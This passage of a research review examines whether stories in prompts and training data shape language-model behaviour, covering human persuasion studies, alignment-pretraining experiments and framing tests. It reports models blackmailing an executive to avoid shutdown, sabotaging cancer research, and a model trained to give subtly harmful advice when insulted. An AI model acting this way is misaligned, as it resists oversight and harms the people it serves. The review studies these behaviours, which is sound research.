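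Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In *Blessings or burdens*, an interview study of Asian family caregivers, many described a duty to respect a dying relative's wishes and a fear of later regret. Yet *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* notes that families can and do veto a dead relative's choice to donate organs. ScienceBlog reports on a review of 11 studies in which fulfilling a last wish, often something as simple as playing a favourite song, benefited patients and relatives. None of these sources shows how often people grant such wishes, or whether they would have granted the same request if the person asking had not been dying.

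The evidence on ordinary promises is much better. In *Promises on the go*, researchers gave students at a German cafeteria €4. Of those who promised to pay back at least half, 63% did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable penalty. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% paid any back. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*, from the Norwegian business school NHH, describes an experiment in which about 28% of participants lied to claim a reward. Asking them first to promise to be truthful lowered the rate by 7 percentage points if they actively chose to promise, but the effect disappeared when "Yes" was already selected.

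Promises seem to influence the people who choose to make them. When a user tells a model about a promise to their grandmother, the user made that promise. If a prompt instead casts the model as a grandson who has already given his word, the model still has not chosen to promise anything, much like the participants with the preselected "Yes". The human results therefore give little reason to expect a promise in a story to bind a model, though the model might still continue the scene the way stories usually do.

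Experiments on breaking moral rules also measure judgment and action separately. *Are liars ethical* (2014) found in three studies that people who lied to help others were seen as more moral, but approving of someone else's kind lie does not mean agreeing to tell one. *Wronging past rights* (Meyers, Białek and colleagues, 2019) did measure willingness to act. Across two experiments with 1,592 participants, people were more willing to continue an immoral and futile action if they had already sacrificed something for it. Fiction has a similar convention, in which the heroes press on so that a friend will not have died in vain. But because the action in the experiments was futile, the result does not show whether people would break a rule to save a life.

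### Which of these routes a language model could share

Several of the human explanations depend on features that nobody has shown in a language model. On the transportation questionnaire, readers report whether activity in the room distracted them and whether the story changed their life. A model can answer these questions too, but it may only be imitating the answers readers give. The theory also assumes that people have limited attention, so following the plot leaves less for criticism. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation of how parts of a text relate to one another, and the shared name is no evidence that a gripping plot uses up capacity the model needs to recognise a harmful request.

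People and models also differ in memory. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of 0.27 standard deviations immediately after a story and 0.20 after delays of a week to two years. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a story in it has no influence on a later conversation unless the product carries some of the text over. Rahmani and colleagues also suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the audiences they attract. This advantage disappears with a model, which processes whatever a user sends.

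Reduced counter-arguing has a more plausible counterpart in language models. A story can give a model fewer of the cues that safety training taught it to respond to, just as it gives a human reader fewer claims to dispute. Researchers could easily adapt the false-notes test by asking a model to mark anything doubtful in a story, or in a plain text of equal length with the same facts, and separately measuring how often it grants the request that follows. If the model marked fewer problems in the story and complied more often after it, that would suggest a similar process. However, a model might find a problem when asked to look for one and ignore it when writing an ordinary reply.

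Findings about hidden persuasion apply only partly to language models, because the human studies used stories with an implicit message, whereas the prompts in question contain an open request. A story can disguise the user's reasons for a request, but the model still has to respond to the request itself.

Identification is the closest match to the mixture account of models, in which a story gives more weight to a character who would say yes. Even so, the human results are a poor guide to what role-play does to a model. Green and Brock told some readers to immerse themselves in the murder story as an actor would, and to become the victim's older sibling. In the third experiment, these readers reported trying harder to become the character than readers with neutral instructions (46.8 against 32.8 out of 60), but they were no more absorbed and their beliefs were no closer to the story. The instruction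 asked students to imagine something, whereas a similar instruction to a model can determine whose words come next, so it could have a large effect on the model even though it didn't change the students' beliefs.

Labeling a story as fact or fiction could help test whether it affects a model the way it affects human readers. The label made little difference to Green and Brock's readers, even in the fourth experiment, where they had to confirm it before they began reading. For a model, a fiction label may change the task from giving advice to writing a story. If a model complied more often when the same story was labeled fiction, transportation as seen in human readers would be a poor explanation for the increase.

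A model could also learn human responses to stories from its pretraining text, without having any of these psychological processes. But that text may show people keeping promises and honouring last wishes more or less often than they do in life. For example, a son who keeps his father's recipes makes a better story than one who quietly modernises the menu, so the text may overrepresent that kind of loyalty.

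## Evidence from training data: do the stories a model learns from shape its behaviour?

For a model to learn to expect characters to agree to deathbed requests, its training text would have to contain many such scenes, and most would have to end in agreement. That expectation would also have to persist through post-training. Researchers have surveyed how much narrative the training text contains, but not how the stories end. Several teams have also changed a model's training text and measured the effect on its behaviour, mostly using text about AI.

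### How much narrative the training text contains

Researchers can't easily find out what commercial models learned from, so they study the collections they can inspect. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Books are only one source of stories, because people also tell them in forum posts, blogs and reviews.

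Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, looked at Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens of mostly English text. They didn't divide it into stories and non-stories, but scored passages on 12 features:

- Five features concern characters: how far the text takes someone's perspective, how central their emotions and their thoughts are, whether anyone changes, and whether there is conflict.
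- Four concern the setting: concreteness, sensory detail, and how firmly the text fixes a time and a place.
- Three concern events: how many there are, how often they follow one another in time, and how often one causes or enables the next.

In one example, the narrator walks into an interview room, finds twice as many people on the panel as expected, and notices their own hands shaking. The passage scores high on characters and events but low on setting, because nothing identifies the room or the day.

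The team rated 400 passages by hand and had a language model rate another 25,000. They then trained two much smaller models to imitate those ratings and used the models to score about 13 million three-sentence passages. On 200 hand-rated passages held back for checking, the small model's agreement with people on characters and setting averaged 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. Human raters agreed with one another at 0.75 on characters and 0.69 on setting, so the model did nearly as well.

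Passages with a strong inner perspective were rare. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, scored high on perspective and conflict and lower on setting events at a specific time, while Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections took a character's perspective most. Texts within a category varied widely. Reddit documents varied more than the sample as a whole, so adding more Reddit to a training mix would add stories of different kinds.

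These scores can't show what share of Dolma is narrative, because the team drew three quarters of the sample from passages that an earlier filter had marked as probably narrative. Johnson and colleagues also say they did not establish a causal link between narrative in the training text and what models do. The features record whether a passage contains conflict or emotion, but not how the story turns out. To learn whether dying wishes are usually granted in the training text, someone would have to find those scenes and count the outcomes.

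### Training models on good and bad AI

The most direct way to test how training text affects a model is to change the text and retrain the model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI. They wanted to know whether accounts of deceitful or power-hungry AI are self-fulfilling, so that a model trained on many of them behaves like the AI they describe when told that it is an AI. They call such behaviour misaligned, meaning it goes against what the people responsible for the system intend.

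They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained each version on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a final stage of pretraining that uses longer and better documents. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own values. The team wrote the added documents around 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 out of the training text. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

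| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents in which AI chooses badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents in which AI chooses well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% could be due to the AI's good behaviour in the added documents or to the model reading far more text about such dilemmas. Comparing the last two rows removes most of this ambiguity, because both versions read a similar number of documents about the same situations, and the documents differed mainly in which action the AI took. The two versions ended up 42 percentage points apart on the covered scenarios and 34 points apart on the others. For a small model before post-training, this is strong evidence that the conduct depicted in training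 text can affect what the model chooses to do.

All four versions then went through the same post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. If so, a convention common in the training text could end up weaker in the finished assistant.

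The models were small, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than taking action. The added documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction and film plots, so the result isn't specific to stories.

The team also tried training on fiction alone. One set of texts rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another had nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents written around the test scenarios. When the team told the model that it was the virtuous being, it did better than the model trained on ordinary web text. But the story-trained models had also learned from the filtered text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may not have caused the improvement.

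Tice and colleagues point out that many of the words in fiction go to scenery, plot and other characters, and that the successful documents closely resembled the test. Both points make it seem less likely that a model learns a general rule about dying wishes from novels. But a convention that recurs across a whole literature has many more chances to influence a model than a few thousand new stories do.

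In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat the result on a larger model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

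On the original two-option scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on documents about AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks rather than just answering, the three did not differ overall. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the topic of misalignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

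This resembles the test with the lucky and unlucky folktales, except that here the opposing stories are in the training text instead of the prompt. If depictions of AI set the model's expectations, good and bad depictions should shift its behaviour in opposite directions. They did in situations similar to the training documents, but mostly not in less similar ones. One exception was a blackmail scenario, in which the model trained on depictions of well-behaved AI did better.

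### Did Claude take a test for the start of a thriller?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also uses blackmail as its main example. In an earlier Anthropic test, a model had access to company emails showing that it would soon be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him. The Next Web (2026) reports blackmail rates of 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

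Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's later training had mostly not rewarded such behaviour by accident, partly because further reinforcement learning made it less common. Their preferred explanation is a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety examples were ordinary chats, and none showed the model using tools or acting on its own. They propose that Claude treated the prompt in the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text about how an AI in that position would act.

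This explanation combines a gap in safety training with the pretraining prior, and the evidence for the two parts is not equally strong.

**Renaming the AI.** In a related scenario, where the AI can sabotage cancer research, the team changed only the AI's name, which isolates the link between the name and the trained character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though the rate as Claude was still quite high. In the mixture formula, a new name moves weight away from the assistant. The other character's behaviour could come from science fiction, thrillers about people or the logic of the situation, and the experiment doesn't show which.

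**Adding stories.** The team next trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had skipped the stories. The difference can be attributed to the stories as a whole, but not specifically to the AI's good conduct in them, because there was no third model trained on equally long stories about something else.

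The largest reported fall in blackmail, from 65% to 19%, came from training on a large collection that combined documents about the constitution with fiction about well-behaved AI, so it shows little about the effect of stories alone. In a more useful comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the existing documents lowered blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and their narration showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm. The team doesn't know whether this psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

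The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. But Anthropic's later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's covered mathematics and coding but not safety. The two teams also used different documents. The effects of training documents therefore plausibly last best when post-training reinforces them.

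### Objections to the science-fiction explanation

Anthropic made a stronger claim in public than in the technical report. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the report, Anthropic said only that the model most likely learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

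The experiments don't support the stronger statement. Kind stories can reduce blackmail even if wicked stories didn't cause it. To test whether they did, Anthropic would have had to remove stories about evil AI from the pretraining text, or add more of them, and see whether blackmail changed. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filtered model, but their filter also removed factual discussion of AI.

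Stories about people could also explain the behaviour. An employee who is about to lose their job and discovers the boss's secret is a familiar character, and a secret affair mentioned early in a thriller usually matters later. If the model was following that convention, the result would be more relevant to dying wishes than if it was imitating science fiction, because the convention is a general rule of plot.

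A model might also choose blackmail without having learned it from stories. In a sample of its reasoning, one model argued that being shut down would stop it from achieving the goal it had been given, and that blackmail would prevent the shutdown. A system that is good at planning could reach that conclusion by itself, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post whose title refers to the idea that stories can make themselves come true, argues along similar lines. It weakly favours removing fiction about psychotic AI from the training text and suggests that adding positive stories might help a little, but argues that it would be hard to remove the underlying principles that explain why a powerful system might seek more power.

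Anthropic's most efficient remedy was to train a model on chats rather than stories. In these chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. In separate work, Anthropic also reduced such misconduct by combining documents about a model's written specification with further training on how to behave. These results show that developers have other ways to change the behaviour, but they don't show what caused it, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

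### Stories with no AI in them

The studies so far leave open whether a model learns how to behave from human characters, as it would have to for stories about dying wishes to affect what it agrees to do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) is the best evidence that it can. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In some stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. In the rest, the conversation stays polite and the advice is good.

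They then tested the model in ordinary conversations on topics that were not in the stories. When only 100 of the 6,000 stories contained the sabotage, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with an insult. So the assistant had learned from human characters to respond to a specific trigger in a specific way, and did the same outside fiction. The dying-wish convention is a similar rule, in which the trigger is a last request and the response is to agree.

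Models also learned preferences that no character stated. In another experiment, the advisers' body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, but they gave good help either way. Researchers then asked the trained models to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone. Models trained on stories about advisers who liked spreadsheets chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time, compared with 16% for models trained on stories about advisers who disliked them. The figure was 43% after training on neutral stories and 36% for a model trained on no stories.

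Training on any stories can shift a model in unexpected ways. In a third experiment, the stories presented both sides of an argument about whether to help people alive today or future generations. The model chose a charity for future generations 16% of the time before training, and 69% of the time after training on stories that gave neither side an advantage. This is why it matters that Anthropic compared its story-trained model with one trained on no extra stories.

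The model learned more from some characters than from others. The researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different odd habits, such as talking about bees or about crows when told not to do something. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. They call this the affinity effect. If it also holds for storytelling conventions, a model should learn more from a kind grandson who reads his grandmother her poem than from a cold heir who ignores her, even if both appear equally often.

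But these stories were short, had little plot and were concentrated at the end of training. The models also mostly produced them as answers to a user who asked for a story, which is closer to post-training than to training on novels. The experiments therefore show that stories about people can teach an assistant a conditional habit, but not that the deathbed scenes scattered through ordinary pretraining text have done so.

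### How easily later training overrides earlier reading

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, suggest that the timing matters a lot. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a fair but sometimes costly charter, and others on as much text about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained all the models to do the job, using 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

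When the two approaches later conflicted, models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the other approach, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time. They could still describe the charter and still said they preferred rules to profit.

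The charter had much less influence when the models were trained with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. Some models quoted phrases from the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A model can therefore learn how characters like it are supposed to behave and still act differently. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and their simplified training may not match what large companies do.

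This suggests that storytelling conventions learned in pretraining influence a model most where post-training is ambiguous or doesn't cover the situation. A few post-training examples in which an assistant sympathises with a grieving user but still declines might be enough to cancel the effect of many deathbed scenes in the pretraining data. If the assistant gave in instead, the examples could make the model comply more often, and researchers who tested only the finished model might mistakenly attribute this to the fiction it was pretrained on.

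### Switching off the parts that respond to stories

Another approach is to look for traces of the training text inside the model, without changing the text itself. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, three fairly small models that had only been pretrained. They ran the models on thousands of short texts, ranging from barely to strongly narrative, and recorded which internal components became more active as the text became more story-like. Then they ablated (switched off) those components.

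The clearest results came from features, which are patterns that a separate program finds in a model's internal activity. The researchers switched off 1,211 features in Llama, about 0.1% of the total. This made the model worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for more narrative text. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen features did not have a larger effect on more narrative text.

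The change also showed in what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. With the features most closely linked to characters switched off, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem.

In the test most relevant to storytelling conventions, the models had to choose the sensible ending for a four-sentence story in English. Switching off the narrative features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than switching off random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. Accuracy on elementary science questions did not fall in the same way. These features therefore appear to help a model predict how a story should end, as the pretraining account requires.

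However, Liu and colleagues did not test whether any model would grant or refuse a request, and models without post-training have little trained refusal for a story to overcome. Some of the features also seemed to respond to punctuation more than to plot. The same method could test a post-trained assistant on the dying-wish and grief versions of the poem request. If the wish raised compliance only while the narrative features were on, that would link the effect to how the model processes stories. Researchers would need to check that, with those features off, the model could still identify who was dying and what they wanted, because losing those facts could also remove the effect.

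### From rogue AI to dying wishes

Most of these studies concern stories about AI and the model's own misconduct. In the blackmail test, the model threatens someone without being asked and acts against the people it works for, whereas a model that grants a dying wish does what a user wants. The blackmail results therefore don't predict whether a model will grant the wish, and training that makes a model more principled could make it either kinder to a grieving user or firmer about its rules.

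The model's role also differs. In the blackmail scenario it is an AI inside an invented company, and in the related sabotage scenario a change of name made it misbehave much more often. When a user writes about their own grandmother, the model is still the assistant, the role that post-training covers best. None of the studies tested whether dying wishes, promises or heroic emergencies make a model more likely to comply.

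Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a model on a few thousand stories each, matched for length and warmth. In the first set, kind characters grant a dying person's request. In the second, equally kind characters gently decline it, and in the third nobody is dying. They would then give all three copies the dying-wish and grief versions of the poem request, or of another harmless request that models sometimes refuse. If the convention matters, the wish should raise compliance most in the first copy and least in the second.

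Even then, the result would show only that stories can teach the link. To find out whether ordinary pretraining already teaches it, researchers would have to remove deathbed requests from a training collection, train a model from scratch and compare it with one trained on the full collection. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* shows that this is possible, but each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Dying wishes would also be harder to filter out than discussion of AI, because no short list of words identifies them.

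## Experiments with harmless tasks and changed framing

When a model declines a dangerous request, it may have recognised the danger, or the wording may resemble examples from its safety training. A story could affect either, so a change in the refusal rate is hard to attribute to the story. Harmless tasks, such as writing a poem about a lighthouse to fulfil someone's dying wish, avoid this problem because developers don't train models to refuse them.

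Models agree to nearly every harmless request, so a story can hardly raise the rate of agreement. Researchers therefore give the model a choice, such as which of two instructions to follow or how much money to give away, and test whether changing the framing changes the choice.

### Two instructions that cannot both be followed

Geng and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of harmless instructions that are easy to follow alone but contradict each other. In one pair, the model has to describe the events at a museum night, with one instruction requiring it to stress only their entertainment value and the other only their educational value.

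Suppose the prompt gives the entertainment instruction, then a short phrase that casts the model as a dutiful character in a story, then the educational instruction. If the model writes only about guided tours and talks by curators, a second model labels the answer as educational. This counts as following the framed instruction, because the phrase came right before the educational instruction. An answer about cocktails and live music would count as following the unframed instruction. Answers that follow both instructions or neither get separate labels.

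The researchers then swapped the two instructions, in case the model just preferred writing about education. With 50 pairs in two orders, each phrase got 100 answers from each model, and the phrase's score was the percentage of answers that followed only the framed instruction. To check the second model's labels, the researchers classified 200 answers themselves and agreed with it on all of them.

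They tested 400 phrases, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, which fall into four groups:

- **Hierarchy:** direct commands, claims to be in charge, and endorsements from people in authority.
- **Social obligation:** returned favours, friendly rapport, consistency with past help, and what other assistants do.
- **Emotion:** urgency or distress, guilt, and appeals to virtue.
- **Narrative:** fictional role-play, hypotheticals, and a legitimate purpose such as preparing training materials.

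Without any phrase, the five open models mostly tried to do both tasks. Meaningful phrases produced a rise of 43% to 233% over nonsense text, or 12 to 28 percentage points. Kimi-K2 had the largest relative rise, from 12% with nonsense to 40% with meaningful phrases, partly because it started so low.

The strategies ranked in a similar order across models, with a Kendall's W of 0.84 (0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means identical rankings). Appeals to return a favour, claims to be in charge and direct commands ranked near the top. Narrative was the weakest group, with an average score of 38%, compared with 55% for hierarchy and 45% each for social obligation and emotion. The table gives the scores for the three narrative strategies, with nonsense text and urgency for comparison.

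| Model | Nonsense text | Urgency or distress | Fictional role-play | Legitimate purpose | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 12.0% | 47.7% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.1% | 70.4% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.1% | 66.0% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 37.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 21.3% | 51.5% | 40.4% | 31.8% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 24.1% | 39.7% | 30.4% | 20.2% |

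The group's low average is mostly due to the hypotheticals, which did no better than nonsense overall and did worse in three of the five models. It doesn't show that models ignore fiction, since role-play averaged 47%, the same as all 400 phrases together. But four of the five models responded more to plain urgency than to role-play. The exception was Mistral-7B, where narrative was the strongest group. Geng and colleagues attribute that model's unusual results to a limited grasp of social cues.

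The method measures which of two competing instructions the model follows. A phrase about a crisis indicates which answer the user needs more urgently, and a sensible assistant would take that into account. A hypothetical suggests that the user doesn't much need the answer. The ranking may therefore reflect how clearly each phrase signals the user's priorities, without any effect from storytelling conventions. The role-play example has a further problem, because describing a "dutiful" character who will carry out the instruction is close to giving another instruction.

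The phrases also average only eight words, which is one reason Geng and colleagues expect their design to understate the effect of narrative framing. They leave open whether their results hold for longer and more natural text.

### Emotional sentences and emotional conversations

Researchers have studied emotional framing for longer than story framing. A 2023 study called EmotionPrompt tested six models on 45 tasks, and according to *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), it found that emotional prefixes substantially affected performance. More recently, in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, including school mathematics and medicine, but accuracy usually changed very little.

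On the mathematics test, four models answered between 93.9% and 95.0% of the questions correctly without an emotional sentence, and adding one before the question never changed a model's score by more than two points. Stronger wording made little further difference on the medical test, and sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by a model. The effects varied more on questions about everyday social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

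Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased the mathematics questions in an emotional tone, which lowered scores much more. In the surprised version, all four models lost between 6 and 8 points. Most of the loss came from rewriting the question, but if the researchers had tested only paraphrases, they might have concluded that emotion makes models worse at arithmetic.

Accuracy is a poor measure of compliance, though, because a model that gets a sum wrong has still attempted what the user asked. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring compliance by testing how far models encourage a user who wants approval for a rash decision. In one scenario, a 29-year-old office worker wants to quit and write full time. The user has about 500 followers, earns $75 a month from writing and has six months of savings. The user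 asks whether this is a good choice and, after the first answer, asks the model just to say that it will be fine.

The user gave all the facts in a single message, spread them over several messages without emotion, or spread them over several messages while also expressing burnout, loneliness or desperation. Another model, which was not told which version it was reading, scored each reply on eight points, such as praise and warnings about money. The researchers combined these into a single score from 0 to 100.

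Average encouragement was 12.2 with a single message, 18.6 with several neutral messages and 31.5 with several emotional ones. The last two conditions used the same number of messages, so the difference between them, 12.9 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 19.7), is the better estimate of the effect of emotion. Using the single message as the baseline would have overstated that effect at 19.3 points.

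Results varied widely across the six commercial models. Encouragement rose by 22.6 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.2 in GPT-5.5, but fell by 3.1 in Claude Opus 4.8, a change that was not statistically significant. Shin and colleagues report that Opus responded to the user's vulnerability with more caution. The Opus result counts against any simple claim that sadness makes models agreeable, and it suggests that a developer can train a model to respond to the same cue in the opposite way.

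Burnout is a reason to leave a job, so the emotional version strengthened the case for quitting, even though the researchers say the facts were identical in the neutral and emotional versions. Some of the increase could therefore be a reasonable response to new information. A matched control would need a user who is equally desperate about something unrelated to the decision, as in the grief version of the lighthouse request.

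Whether the emotion is positive or negative may matter too. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), positive emotional prompts made models more sycophantic, while negative ones barely did. This seems to conflict with the effect of distress on encouragement, although that experiment used a whole conversation about the user's life rather than separate emotional prompts.

Other researchers have used upsetting scenarios. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) found that anxiety-inducing prompts made some models' answers more biased on an established test. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), traumatic narratives raised ChatGPT's reported anxiety, and mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to the starting level. A model that reports anxiety after a traumatic story may only be continuing the text in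 a fitting way. Neither result concerns whether a model would grant a request.

### Bedtime stories before a sharing game

Whole stories come into play in an experiment by Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*. They gave copies of Llama 3.1 70B a story and then had them play a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of five rounds, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally. With four players, the payoff for a round is:

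Payoff = 10 − own contribution + 1.5 × (total contributions) / 4

Each player ends the round with 15 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contribute, so in a single round they always earn more by contributing nothing.

Eight of the stories were about cooperation, including versions of The Three Musketeers and the tale of a family pulling up a turnip together. For comparison, some players received a nonsense story, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or nothing. The researchers measured cooperation as the share of all available tokens that the players contributed. They also ran games in which one of the four players never contributed, and measured the share contributed by the other three.

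| What the players received | All four can contribute | One never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Instruction to maximise their own reward | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Nonsense stories (two) | 0.66 and 0.72 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Cooperation stories (eight) | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.72 |

The cooperation stories raised the average from 0.55 with no story to 0.86, but the nonsense stories also raised it, to 0.69, so over a third of the increase had nothing to do with the theme of cooperation. A summary of the *Odyssey* did slightly worse than one of the nonsense stories. Once one player refused to contribute, the cooperation stories had almost no advantage over the nonsense stories, with averages of 0.61 and 0.60. A story may affect how the players start, but they also respond to what the others do.

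A more serious problem is that the researchers told each player that a bedtime story their mother read every night influences their behaviour. If the story praises teamwork, this amounts to an instruction to cooperate. The nonsense stories came with the same introduction, but they had no lesson for a player to apply. A fairer test would put the story in the prompt without saying that it should affect anything.

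In another experiment, each player received a text drawn at random from the same set. Players told to maximise their own reward earned the most, 90.9 tokens over the five rounds, while those given cooperation stories averaged between 63.6 and 68.2. Großmann and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the effect. But a player who keeps contributing while others hold back will earn less, so low earnings would be expected if the stories still encouraged players to contribute.

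Großmann and colleagues also mention a preliminary result in which models given stories about looking after oneself played much as they did when told to maximise reward. If that holds up, stories with opposite lessons push the model in opposite directions, as the pretraining account predicts. They suggest that the stories may resemble passages in the training text and activate related contexts. They add that the cooperation stories are full of words about teamwork, which could affect play even without a plot, and that they did not control for the stories' emotional tone or complexity.

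It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond this game. The experiment used a single model, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can play a repeated game differently when researchers only reword its description.

### The same investigation told as three stories

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) made the story part of the task. They built three text games with the same structure, in which the player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computer system or a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages and six locations. At every turn the player can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. They ran 1,890 sessions with three models, each time giving the model one of ten personalities, such as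 "methodical and thorough".

The models read most in the computer story, talked most in the disease story and tested most in the mansion murder mystery. The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three actions as the assigned personality did. A simple program could identify the story with at least 99.7% accuracy from a record of how a model had played.

Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors and attribute them to pretraining data, in which medical text often involves consultations, computer text involves manuals and crime text involves forensic evidence. They tested this explanation in three ways.

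If the models favoured a different action in each story because it worked best there, taking that action more often should correlate with success. It did for reading in the computer story. But in two of the three models, talking more in the disease story and testing more in the mansion story correlated with less success. This counts against the idea that the models had found the best way to play, although failure may have caused the talking, since a model that is stuck may keep asking people questions.

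To test whether the action names mattered, the researchers replaced words such as "read" and "talk" with meaningless codes. Talking rose from 31% to 52% of GPT-4o's actions in the disease story, so the word "talk" can't have drawn the model to conversation. Each story had only seven sessions, and the similar rise in testing in the mansion story was not statistically significant.

Before running a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, the researchers predicted that it would involve more talking than the average of the first three, because cooking is often sociable. Talking made up 21.3% of actions in the kitchen game, compared with an average of 17.7%. However, the prediction was not demanding, because the average was low, mainly due to the computer story's 6.2%. The kitchen game was only slightly above the mansion story (18.3%) and well below the disease story (28.6%).

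In a smaller experiment that is the most relevant to compliance, the researchers told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions reading, talking or testing. The model usually took the requested action more often, but its compliance with the same instruction depended on the story, differing by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. In the mansion story, the instruction to run tests had no measurable effect, which Wang and colleagues think is because the model was already testing as much as it could.

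So a story can change how far a model follows a fixed instruction, even when the instruction is harmless. But the effect comes from the setting, and the researchers did not vary the plot. Running tests is a professional habit of detectives, which a model could have learned from police manuals as easily as from crime novels. The games also differed slightly in the number of characters and documents, and nobody checked the training text for the proposed associations.

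### Asking for money for one person or for many

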